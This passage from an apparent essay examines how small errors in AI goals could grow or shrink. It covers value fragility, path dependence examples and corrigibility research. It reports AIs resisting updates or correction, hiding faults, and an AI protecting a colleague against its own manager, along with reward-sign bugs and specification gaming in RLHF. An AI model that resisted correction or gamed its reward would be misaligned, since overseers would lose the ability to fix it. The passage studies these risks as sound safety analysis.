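The rewards from two fairly small open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, though one result on random text was ambiguous. But in earlier experiments, optimising too hard against small reward models had made the results worse. Kwa and colleagues think this was probably because errors and true value were not independent. Their theorems therefore explain how a small error can become a large one, but they do not show that present training methods are safe or that those methods will lead to disaster.

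*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses omissions like those in Yudkowsky's essay. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, and spending them on the omitted attributes does not improve the robot's score, so the robot keeps moving resources away from those attributes.

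One of their examples is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best arrangement sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the designers reward only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. The system ends up with about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for the others. The total falls to about 14, a loss of about 30%, which is serious but not ruinous.

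The theorem's conclusion is far worse because it assumes that omitted attributes can fall much lower. If at least one of them can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete objective eventually leads to any given level of disaster. The theorem also assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, which diminishing returns can ensure. So the harm from leaving something out depends on how bad things can get in that respect. An AI that ignored artistic variety might produce a drab world, whereas one that ignored the suffering of digital minds could produce a world that was outright bad.

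A complete list of attributes would not remove the danger. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that cares about everything people care about but makes different trade-offs. An AI that runs a restaurant might value both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction, and still buy ingredients so cheap that satisfaction disappears. The outcome would be efficient, because no one could improve satisfaction without serving fewer meals, but the owners would dislike it.

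The size of the loss depends on which combinations of goods are possible. Suppose people value a world at 2a + b, where a and b are the amounts of two goods, and the AI values it at a + 2b. If a and b can add up to at most 1, people would choose a = 1, which is worth 2 to them, while the AI chooses b = 1, which is worth only half as much to them. If the limit is instead a² + b² ≤ 1, the best world is worth 2.24 to people and the AI's choice is worth 1.79, a loss of about a fifth.

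Cross and colleagues also study AIs whose goals match human ones in most situations. In one example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction. The operators value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. The AI agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. One way to model optimisation is to start with equally likely settings and make the probability of each proportional to e^(kg), where g is the AI's value for that setting and k is its optimising power. Although the AI agrees with the operators about three of the four settings, the chance of a crash rises from 25% at k = 0 to 70% at k = 10 and over 99% at k = 50.

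The paper's most general result of this kind applies to worlds that can vary continuously. Developers might require the AI's goal to differ from the human one by only a tiny amount, except in a tiny proportion of cases. However strict they make these limits, some goal will meet them and still lead to the worst possible world. The proof constructs such a goal by adding a narrow spike of high value to the correct goal at that world.

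This shows that such goals exist but not that training is likely to produce them, and Cross and colleagues describe the goal in their proof as not particularly natural. Estimating the danger requires knowing how likely training is to produce each possible goal. Even if we assume that simpler goals are more likely, the probability of catastrophe can be almost anything, depending on how we measure simplicity.

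### Goals that make the outcome worse than nothing

Some small errors could make the future outright bad. In an essay on the site Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik calls an AI a "near miss" if it is almost aligned but wrong in a possibly disastrous way. In his SignFlip case, an AI has a perfect representation of human values, V, but a stray particle striking its memory or a programmer's missing minus sign makes it maximise −V. It would then create the worst world it could, as measured by V.

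If an AI's goal is reversed, a more exact goal makes the outcome worse. An AI that minimised the number of paperclips would do little harm, since most futures contain few paperclips. An AI that minimised what people value, based on a complete account of human values, would know exactly what they find most terrible. Tomasik applies the point to moral campaigning. A reversed AI would have no reason to torment insects unless people cared about them, so campaigners who persuaded people to care would add insects to its victims.

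MisconfiguredMinds, his other case, is less extreme and slightly more realistic. People ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it creates suffer from severe depression or anxiety. Each region of space would contain far less suffering than under SignFlip, because the AI is not aiming at suffering. But this case is much more like a subtly bad outcome, because people might go on believing that the new minds were happy, especially if they relied on the AI's own tests of happiness. Anyone alive in a SignFlip world would recognise it as a horror.

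Tomasik also gives a rough calculation for someone whose main aim is to reduce suffering. Suppose that, without values opposed to suffering, the future would contain a millionth of the suffering it could. Preventing that suffering would do far less good than a reversal could do harm, so the existence of such values would be harmful in expectation if SignFlip had a probability above one in a million. Tomasik calls this simplistic and has no settled view of the overall balance. He is also unsure whether near misses would cause more suffering than other AIs. An AI with no interest in human values might simulate beings in agony because that was useful to it, while one with nearly correct values might at least avoid the worst kinds of pain.

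In one small-scale case, a coding error reversed an AI's goal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), from OpenAI, describes using human ratings to train a language model for tasks such as continuing a text in a positive tone. A change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored text that people would rate poorly. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty that kept the model close to natural language, so the model kept writing fluently. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

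The forum post *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* says its writer had assumed that outcomes worse than extinction were extremely improbable until reading about this incident. There seems to be no well-founded estimate of the probability. A complete reversal would probably not last long in a monitored system because it is so conspicuous. Anyone who had looked at a few samples during OpenAI's training run would have seen that something was wrong. As safeguards, Tomasik suggests error-correcting memory, routine checks and separate teams that each specify the goal independently. Current language models also don't store their goals as a formula with a single sign that a stray particle could change. In OpenAI's case, the sign was in the training code.

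Partial reversals would be harder to see. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes reversed preferences as "ubiquitous" in human feedback and proposes a training method that tolerates them. Scattered mistakes of this kind partly cancel out, but systematic ones might not. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area inverted a reward model's preferences in seven others. Accidental errors would have to be very one-sided to have that effect, and an inversion across so many areas should be easy to detect. A slightly wrong concept of happiness seems more likely to go undetected than a reversed sign, because the people monitoring the AI may share it.

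### When small errors stay small

In many settings, small errors have small effects. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research outline that treats fragility as a real danger, makes this point about goals with a smooth peak. Suppose the value of a world x is −(x − a)², so that the best world is x = a. If an AI aims for a + 0.1 instead, the loss is only 0.01, because value changes very little near its peak.

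A more general guarantee does not require smoothness at all. Let f be the true value of a world and g the AI's estimate of it, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε in any possible world. Call the best world x* and the AI's choice x. The AI prefers x to x*, so g(x) ≥ g(x*), and therefore

f(x) ≥ g(x) − ε ≥ g(x*) − ε ≥ f(x*) − 2ε

However hard the AI optimises, the loss cannot exceed twice the largest error. This limit offers little protection against the spike that Cross and colleagues construct, because the spike is a huge error in a tiny number of worlds. The second premise can therefore be true when errors are small in almost every world, though it is false when they are small in all of them. Developers can only test the cases they can produce, so their evidence can only show that errors are small in almost every world. If a spike filled a trillionth of the possible worlds, a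 test of a billion random ones would have about a 99.9% chance of missing it, but a powerful enough optimiser would find it.

Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, doubts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that training would leave errors of that sort. She argues that Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of value, so they are weak evidence about smaller changes. By the same reasoning, human faces would be fragile, since a face without a nose looks very wrong. Yet image generators trained on photographs almost never omit the nose. People leave things out when they write a description from memory, but systems that learn from many examples make other mistakes. Grace thinks an AI that learned her values as well as AIs have learned what faces look like might carry them out better than she does.

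But a generator only has to make typical faces, whereas an optimiser looks for the image that scores highest. When researchers adjust an image to make part of a neural network respond as strongly as possible, with no other constraint, they tend to get noise and meaningless patterns instead of a perfect example. An AI that had learned to act as a decent person typically would is like the face generator. An AI that searched every possible future for the one that scored highest might produce the equivalent of the noise. A change that is small in an AI's internal representation may also be large to people, so two concepts of happiness that are almost the same in that representation may seem very different to us.

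Grace also argues that human values occupy a region rather than a single point. People differ, and even one person might reach different values after reflection, depending on accidents along the way. If an AI's values fell within that region, its decisions would, in expectation, be no worse for a given person than some other human's. This argument is persuasive about disasters, but another human's ideal future might still fall far short of a great one. Grace grants that the loss could be huge if only one's own values lead to a great future, but adds that anyone who believes this has more general problems to worry about than AI.

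Carlsmith thinks examples like paperclips make value fragility look more plausible than it should, and he suggests a case closer to what developers are trying to build. Suppose an AI tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly wrong concept of each. In most situations it will do the same things as an AI with the right concepts, and it's unclear how much optimisation would be needed to make their behaviour diverge. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post about the project with the reversed reward, contains a mild example. OpenAI asked raters only to check that summaries were accurate. The raters preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the original, so the models learned to copy. The summaries were not what OpenAI wanted, but they did no obvious harm.

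The same slight error could matter more if the AI had more freedom. Suppose an assistant's concept of honesty covers only whether each statement is true. People may not notice the gap while it answers simple questions. If it later chose what information millions of people received, and tried hard to win their approval, it could mislead them with true statements that left out important facts. Carlsmith's case suggests that the danger depends on how many options the AI has and how hard it searches them, as well as on the size of the error. Experiments on language models can test how such concepts carry over to new situations, but only at current levels of capability.

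### Limiting or dividing the optimisation

If strong optimisation causes the trouble, developers might build AIs that optimise less. A "quantiliser", which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction of plans instead of taking the top one. In the example with a billion plans and a small heavy-tailed error, the top-scoring plan has an expected true value of 0.06, while a random choice from the highest-scoring thousandth gives about 3.3. Choosing this way makes any plan at most a thousand times as likely as choosing at random from all the plans would. So if one plan in a billion is disastrous, the chance of picking it is at most one in a million.

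*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It sets out conditions under which a capable enough AI will cause a catastrophe if it pursues almost any fixed goal about outcomes. Under the same conditions, limiting the AI's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot does no damage if it leaves every attribute omitted from its objective exactly as it was, but it would have to know what those attributes were. They also consider letting people correct the objective as they see the results, which makes errors less likely to accumulate.

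Restraint loses some value, since the quantiliser gives up plans worth about 6 for one worth about 3.3. On linear moral views, a civilisation that always settled for fairly good plans could fall far short of the best outcome for that reason alone. People who controlled an obedient superintelligence might want it to optimise as hard as possible for their own values, and a company whose AI held back might lose customers to one whose AI did not.

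Grace expects the market to favour some restraint. Customers do not want an AI that pursues their stated goal with destructive side effects, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. But she accepts that the market would allow more of these side effects than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on those who are not customers. Mistreated digital minds would be among them.

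Carlsmith notes that many people are also reassured by the idea that power will stay divided among many AIs or people, so that no single flawed goal shapes everything, but he has not found a compelling argument for this view. If one AI wants paperclips, another staples and a third drawing pins, a universe divided between them is no better than one full of paperclips. Agents that bargain well might even act like a single agent with a combined goal. Competition could stop each agent from pushing its goal to an extreme, though Carlsmith struggles to think of a convincing example.

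Division clearly helps if at least one agent has the right values. Suppose that one agent in ten does, and that value is proportional to resources. An equal division then guarantees a tenth of the possible value, while a contest that each agent is equally likely to win gives a 10% chance of all of it. The expected value is the same, but division removes the risk of getting nothing. Division could also raise the expected value if the agents traded, with each giving up what it cared about least. But it could lower the expected value if some agents wanted things that were outright bad, because one cruel owner of digital minds might do more harm than several kind ones could make up for.

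## How early choices grow into lasting differences

The third premise is that some early differences grow and then persist. A choice that looks minor at the time, such as which of several owners or AIs gets a slight lead, might decide how power is divided in the long run. Growing and persisting are separate properties, and most of what researchers know about them comes from probability theory and economic history rather than from research on AI.

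### Growing without lasting, and lasting without growing

If you repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1, dropping any whole part each time, two starting numbers that differ by a millionth will be about half a unit apart after 19 steps. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to initial conditions, and it is characteristic of chaotic processes. But neither sequence stays above the other. In the long run, almost every starting number gives a sequence that spends equal time in equal-sized parts of the range, so the tiny difference affects where the sequence is at a given step but not its average. Similarly, a small disturbance in the air might change which day a storm arrives without changing the climate.

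By contrast, if a clock is set five minutes fast but keeps good time, the error lasts as long as the clock does without growing.

Some differences last a very long time but eventually disappear. Suppose a country is either free or unfree and has a 10% chance of switching each century. If it starts free, the chance that it is free is 55% after ten centuries and 50.6% after twenty, by which time its starting point hardly matters. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) draws on a theorem about such processes. If there are finitely many states, the rules never change, and every state can eventually lead to every other, the long-run pattern is the same wherever the process began. A permanent difference therefore requires changing rules, an unlimited range of states, or states that become impossible to reach. For example, if free and unfree governments both learned how to prevent any further switch, whichever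 was in power at that moment would last.

A process is path-dependent when its result depends on the order of earlier events. Early chance events change the odds of later ones without fixing them, whereas in a chaotic process the starting point fixes everything that follows. Page's example of path dependence is common law, in which judges usually follow earlier decisions but sometimes overturn them.

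### The Pólya urn

The standard illustration is an urn containing one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls eventually settles, and every final share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The expected final share of red is 1/2 before the first draw and rises to 2/3 if the first ball drawn is red.

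If we start with 100 balls of each colour and keep the same rule, the final share of red will probably be near one half, with a standard deviation of about 0.035. A first red draw raises the expected share only from 0.5 to 0.5025. The first draw has a 67th of its earlier effect because it adds one ball to 200 instead of to two.

An urn that starts with one ball of each colour changes in the same way as it fills. On average, the first draw removes a third of the variance in the final share, the first ten draws remove five-sixths, and the first hundred remove 98%. An intervention to increase the share of red balls would therefore have the most effect at the start.

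MacAskill has compared history to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Schliesser (2022) lists this pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" among MacAskill's contentious claims. The urn shows that a single unchanging rule can produce the pattern, but not that societies follow such a rule. The pattern disappears if each draw instead adds a ball of the opposite colour, because a run of reds then makes blue more likely and the share of each colour always returns to one half.

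Page objects to using the Pólya urn as the model of path dependence because the order of past draws doesn't affect what happens next. Drawing red, red, blue leaves the same balls in the urn as drawing blue, red, red. This is a fair point about how to define path dependence. But two outcomes are close in causes if changing one early event would have changed the result, and that is true of the urn.

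### Competing technologies

People choose technologies for reasons, which balls in an urn do not have. The economist Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that chance can still decide the outcome when every choice is rational. In his model, customers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Half the customers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A customer who prefers A receives

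- from A: a + r × (number of earlier adopters of A)
- from B: b + r × (number of earlier adopters of B)

where a is greater than b, and r is the benefit that each earlier adopter adds. This customer switches to B if B's lead exceeds (a − b)/r. Customers who prefer B switch to A in the same way.

An encyclopedia article by the economic historian Puffert, also titled *Path Dependence*, gives a version with numbers. Customers value their favourite at 10 and the alternative at 8, and each adopter adds 0.1, so a customer switches when the other technology is more than 20 adopters ahead. Once A leads by 21, everyone chooses A and its lead can only grow. Until then, the lead goes up and down like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. If A is ahead by x, its chance of winning is

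(x + 21) / 42

One side wins after an average of 441 customers. If A won at exactly that point, it would have 231 adopters and B would have 210, yet every later customer would choose A. In this model, each customer before the threshold shifts a side's chance of winning by 1/42, or about 2.4 percentage points, whether they arrive first or four-hundredth. The order of arrival still matters because the same 200 people could produce either winner.

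Small incentives also stop working after lock-in. A subsidy of just over 0.5 would win back the customers who naturally prefer B when A leads by 25, but it would have to be more than 8 when A leads by 100.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an early draft of the article, sets out the strong assumptions these results need: customers cannot wait, they consider only present payoffs, and nobody owns or promotes either technology. The benefits of adoption must also keep growing, because both technologies can survive if those benefits level off. If popularity makes a technology worse, as when hydroelectric power uses up the best dam sites, customers move to the less popular one and the market divides evenly. Page adds that growing benefits do not guarantee that history matters, because an option whose benefits grow much faster than its rival's will win regardless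 of early events.

In the example so far, neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur gives another example in which the earliest customers do well but customers as a whole eventually lose out. Technology A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first customer chooses A, and so does everyone else. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 with as many adopters. This large loss occurs because early customers have no reason to accept less so that later ones can have more. Chance plays no part, since the result is the same whatever order the customers arrive in.

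The economists Liebowitz and Margolis reply in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that someone could make money by preventing such a loss. If a company owned B, it could pay early customers to choose it. In this example it would have to pay only the first 20, at a total cost of 63. Once B had 90 adopters, each new customer would gain 21 by choosing B over an unused A, so the company could recover its costs from three of them. This is a strong answer when people know how the technologies will develop, but Puffert points out that in the historical cases they usually didn't.

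### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known real case is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to a typewriter that Christopher Latham Sholes began developing in 1867. Its metal typebars jammed if neighbouring ones struck in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs had no typebars to jam, and the main row of one, the "Ideal" keyboard, held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

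David argues that QWERTY prevailed because teachers first adapted touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s, to that layout. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists more reason to learn QWERTY. Retraining a typist was expensive, whereas a manufacturer could change its keys cheaply, so the other manufacturers adopted QWERTY. By then, better machines were already removing the mechanical reason for the layout.

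To show that the result was bad, David cited wartime US Navy experiments on a keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. They seemed to show that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. Their popular version, *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996), describes the Navy study's flaws. Fourteen typists who switched to Dvorak improved by 75%, while 18 who retrained on QWERTY improved by 28%. But the study measured the Dvorak group's improvement from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the early tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, had reportedly run the experiment himself.

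This reply refutes the claim that the world lost a vastly better keyboard. According to Puffert, the studies that Liebowitz and Margolis prefer put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2–6%, and the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. But the reply does not show that QWERTY won on merit. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's argument about who taught typing, and Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, found strong support for David's side in a statistical study of the keyboard's origins. Most likely, a small early lead produced a standard that has lasted for over a century and is slightly worse than the best alternative. QWERTY is therefore decent evidence that early differences can persist, though not that the resulting losses are large.

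### Railways and the cost of changing back

Railway track width is a clearer example of an accidental choice, and it led to a larger loss. The British engineer George Stephenson built early railways with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had worked on a mining tramway of that width. His rivals for the influential Liverpool and Manchester line proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Later railways matched the lines they connected to, and Stephenson's gauge now covers more than half of the world's routes, although most engineers would have preferred a wider one. Railways could not change gauge gradually as track and trains wore out, because replacements had to fit the equipment still in use.

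Britain's tiny coal wagons were a more expensive mistake. They were obsolete by the early twentieth century, and Puffert cites an estimate that modern replacements would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But collieries owned many of the wagons, and the law required railways to carry them or compensate the owners. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The problem was solved soon after the government nationalised the railways and the mines following the Second World War. A costly arrangement can thus last for decades even when it depends on a rule that a government could change.

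Liebowitz and Margolis would ask whether anyone could have done better at the time. They distinguish between harmless dependence on the past, regrettable results that nobody could have foreseen, and avoidable errors. They count only avoidable errors as market failures, and they know of no proven example. This test is sensible for deciding whether a government should have intervened in a market, but it is too narrow for judging futures. A civilisation that lost most of its possible value through an unforeseeable mistake would have lost just as much as one that had ignored a warning, although nobody could have used the argument to prevent the unforeseeable mistake.

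### The Black Death and serfdom

Political institutions might diverge in a similar way. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that small institutional differences can have large effects at "critical junctures", when a major event upsets the existing order. One of their examples is the Black Death, which killed a large part of Europe's population from 1347. Many peasants in both western and eastern Europe were serfs, who owed labour to a lord and could not freely leave. Acemoglu and Robinson think eastern landlords were slightly better organised and eastern towns slightly weaker.

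The plague made workers scarce, so peasants could demand more for their labour, but landlords also had more to gain by forcing them to stay. The result depended on which side was stronger. In England, Parliament tried to hold down wages in 1351 and failed, peasants revolted in 1381, and serfdom gradually disappeared. In eastern Europe, landlords enlarged their estates and imposed heavier duties. By 1600, on this account, western labourers were largely free, and many eastern peasants were forced to grow grain for western markets.

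Here a huge outside shock amplified the early differences, unlike in the urn, where each draw reinforces the last. But once eastern landlords had gained land and power, they could use both to shape the law in their favour.

Historians dispute both that western and eastern Europe differed only slightly at first and that they differed sharply by the end. Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that western villages had long-established institutions for resisting their lords, while villages in the more recently colonised east did not. If so, the two regions were never very close. Markus Cerman, in *Villagers and Lords in Eastern Europe, 1300–1800* (2012), argues that the usual picture of eastern serfdom is too uniform, since conditions varied widely and many villagers had substantial property rights. Much of the increase in forced labour came in the sixteenth century, when grain exports were growing,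 so the plague may have been only one cause among several. Knowing how the story ended also makes it easy to pick out a small difference as decisive. Eastern governments eventually abolished serfdom, as Russia did in 1861, so even this divergence was not permanent.

### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

Lock-in is a stronger claim than persistence. Under one definition in the survey *What is lock-in*, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say a feature is locked in at a particular time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer forms have more than a trivial chance afterwards. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) quotes this definition.

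In Arthur's market, when A has 231 adopters and B has 210, A does not yet dominate, but its eventual dominance is certain. By Finnveden and his co-authors' definition, lock-in has already happened. In the urn that adds balls of the opposite colour, by contrast, the long-run share of one half is certain from the beginning, so it will persist even though no event locked it in.

The definition has no sharp boundary, because people can disagree about how much uncertainty is "notable". MacAskill, who wrote the Forethought essay, therefore treats lock-in as a strong form of path dependence. He expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. The first draw from the small urn reduces variance by the same proportion, but MacAskill's figure is a personal judgement rather than a calculation from a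 model.

MacAskill uses a roulette ball to answer the objection that the effects of present choices will probably fade because civilisation has always been in flux. The ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. This shows that past change does not rule out future stability, but the ball settles because friction slows it down. Anyone who expects society to settle has to explain what would play the role of friction, and MacAskill's candidates are mostly technologies that do not exist yet.

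### A checklist for claimed cases

Three questions help test any claim that a small early difference will have lasting effects. They apply to the two worlds that differ only in whether the law treats digital minds as property.

1. **What amplifies the difference?** There must be a process that turns a small lead into a large one, and the other outcome must have had a real chance. Owners of digital minds might use their profits to lobby for stronger ownership rights. But if those profits would have produced the same laws from any starting point, the early choice did not matter.
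2. **What preserves it?** Habits, contracts and equipment can preserve an arrangement for decades, but people and machines eventually need replacing. A claim of permanence must explain why the replacements would keep the arrangement going. Companies might, for instance, design every new digital mind to accept being owned.
3. **What could reverse it?** Someone must be able to recognise the problem, gain from solving it and have the power to act. The British government could replace the coal wagons because it could change who owned them. Digital minds might have no vote, and a government that depended on their owners for revenue might have no wish to free them.

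## When errors shrink instead of growing

Digital minds without a vote might still gain legal protection if enough people came to see their treatment as wrong. Optimists about AI expect corrections like this to be common. They think a good outcome doesn't require getting everything right at first, because people, institutions and even AIs keep finding and repairing mistakes. If AI development works this way, most small differences disappear before they can become permanent.

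### A model of growing and shrinking errors

Suppose each step of a process multiplies an error by the same number, r. After n steps, an error that started at e₀ has become

eₙ = e₀ × rⁿ

If each step multiplies an error by r, an error of 0.01 grows to about 1.2 after fifty steps when r is 1.1, and shrinks to about 0.00005 when r is 0.9. The steps might be generations of AI, each of which helps train the next, and the error might be the gap between an AI's aims and what its developers intended. People disagree about whether r is above or below 1 for AI development. The value of r matters more than the size of the first error, since with r at 0.9 even an error of 1 falls to about 0.005 in fifty steps.

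Real processes also add new errors. If each step removes a tenth of the existing error but adds 0.01, the total settles at 0.1, where each step removes as much error as it adds. A single accident that multiplied the error by ten would undo about 22 steps of repair at that rate (r = 0.9).

The multiplier may also depend on the size of the error. Developers can probably repair an AI with slight faults, but one with serious faults might hide them or resist repair. A multiplier of 0.8 + 0.4e, where e is the error, represents this because it is below 1 when e is below 0.5 and above 1 when e is larger. An error that starts at 0.49 then falls to about 0.06 after 30 steps, while one that starts at 0.51 passes 1 after 19 steps.

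A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process ends in the same place. In this example, the basin around zero error includes every error below 0.5. A process that starts at 0.1 ends in the same place as one that starts at 0.3, but near 0.5 a difference of 0.02 can change where the process ends. A wide basin therefore makes small differences harmless only for a process that starts well inside it.

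### AIs that help people correct them

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued in 2017 that some AIs would start well inside such a basin. He calls an AI "corrigible" if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, a later forum post, quotes the core of his argument. An AI will generally prefer to build other AIs that share its preferences, so an AI with a distorted idea of what people want would pass on the distortion. But a corrigible AI prefers to build AIs that share its overseer's preferences, even if it doesn't yet share them perfectly.

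For example, an AI research assistant might wrongly believe that its overseer cares more about speed than accuracy. If it acted on that belief, it would design a fast and careless successor. A corrigible assistant with the same belief would also know that the overseer wants misunderstandings cleared up. It would ask questions, report its doubts and make its successor easier to correct, so the mistake would tend to shrink. Developers would therefore only need to specify human values closely enough for the AI to seek help with the rest.

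This conclusion depends on three premises: the AI wants correction, its overseers can judge what needs correcting, and the repairs carry over to its successors.

Christiano warns that if an AI accepted correction only because doing so served its own long-term values, a slight difference between those values and its overseer's could make the two adversaries. He prefers an AI that acts on what its overseer wants now, including the ability to switch it off. He thinks an AI could predict that its overseer wants this ability without understanding human values in detail, and that more capable AIs would predict it better. But an AI could predict what its overseer wants without caring about it, so training would still have to produce an AI that acts on its predictions.

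Partial training can give an AI a reason to resist more training, according to *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. Suppose an AI expects a reward of 10 if it keeps its present goal and 6 if it accepts an update, both judged by the present goal. It would then gain by blocking the update. The paper proposes asking the AI what reward it would expect if it could block the update without effort, and giving it that reward if it accepts. The AI then gets 10 for accepting and, if blocking takes any effort, less than 10 for blocking. The paper shows how to modify nearly any goal in this way without making the AI worse at its task. The method worked in two experiments in gridworlds, which are very simple simulated environments. It is much harder to tell whether it would work on a superintelligence.

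In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the researcher Max Harms proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, instead of adding it to another goal such as curing cancer. Harms expects superintelligence to cause a catastrophe by default and offers this as a high-risk way to improve the odds. So even someone who believes a corrigible AI would be safe may doubt developers will manage to build one.

The premise about overseers is harder to defend when the outcome is only subtly bad. Christiano thinks it is easier to judge whether an AI's plan would mislead someone than to invent a good deception, which is plausible for many lies. But nobody can measure an AI's motives directly, and overseers may miss errors for other reasons. They may also be mistaken themselves. If a company sees nothing wrong with owning digital minds, a corrigible AI might raise the question, but it would leave the decision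 to the company and help carry it out. The process would then converge on what the overseers want, which could be a bad future.

Repairs might also fail to reach the next generation of AIs. Training improves whatever developers measure, and a trait that they measure poorly can drift. Drift might even start from a kind motive. For example, an AI loyal to a manager might decide that she would never want to harm her colleague, and resolve to protect the colleague against anyone, including the manager. The exception seems harmless, but it gives the AI a reason to stop the manager from changing its mind on this point, and the AI could give its successors the same exception. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes one extension of its method that makes any new AIs corrigible as well, and another that prevents deliberate changes of goal. Neither would obviously prevent an unintended change.

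The basin may therefore be wider for some kinds of mistakes than for others. A mistake about how long the overseer likes reports to be will probably correct itself, but one about who the overseer is, or whether the overseer's corrections count, could disable the process that would have repaired it.

### Whether people's values would converge

The title of *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* raises the possibility that reflection draws different people towards the same good values, in which case the mistakes of any particular overseer would matter less. MacAskill and Moorhouse examine this idea in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They still think that great futures are a narrow target, but they ask whether humanity might hit it anyway.

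One way errors could shrink is if most people with power worked out what makes a future good and then acted on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". If it were strong enough, even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a great future, because the dictator would eventually discover what was valuable and want to bring it about. A surprising number of people who read their early drafts held this view.

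Present agreement is weak evidence that moral views will converge. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but largely because they serve many different purposes. Once technology has provided plenty of both, people will have to decide what they want them for. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could move much further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot must be close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. MacAskill and Moorhouse model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views increases with the square root of time, so reflecting for a hundred times as long makes that distance ten times as large. In this model, differences grow more slowly than they would at r = 1.1, but they do not shrink.

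For errors to shrink, something would have to make people's moral views converge, and moral truth is an obvious candidate. If there are objective moral facts, superintelligent advisers might help everyone find them. But those facts could seem alien to most people, who might not act on them or might avoid learning them. If there are no such facts, motivation is less of a problem, because what is good for each person depends on what that person would want after reflection. But then there is little reason for everyone to reach the same view. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

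Wealth might help, because people who have satisfied their own needs can afford to be generous. The essay tests this on today's billionaires. They own about $16 trillion, which would yield roughly $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This rough comparison gives little reason to expect that people a million times richer would spend most of their resources on others. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival.

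Self-interest has made humanity much richer even though few people set out to enrich the world, so a great future might also come about without anyone aiming for it. But the analogy is weak where the interests of the powerful conflict with those of other beings. For example, people might find it useful to create digital servants with poor lives, and the servants' suffering would not make their owners worse off.

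### Trade between people who disagree

If convergence fails, trade could still give people with different values most of what they want. Trade limits the damage from moral errors without shrinking the errors themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it more promising than full convergence because only some people would need good values, possibly as few as one in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

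In their main example, most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a minority of total utilitarians want as much happiness as possible everywhere. Suppose the majority starts with 99% of every galaxy and the minority with 1%. The majority cares only about the Milky Way, and the minority values all 20 billion reachable galaxies equally. If each group uses its own share, the majority gets 99% of what it wants and the minority gets 1%. Instead, the minority offers its share of the Milky Way in exchange for the majority's share of all the other galaxies.

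| | Majority's value | Minority's value |
|---|---|---|
| Each group uses its own share | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| After the trade | 1 | 0.99999999995 |

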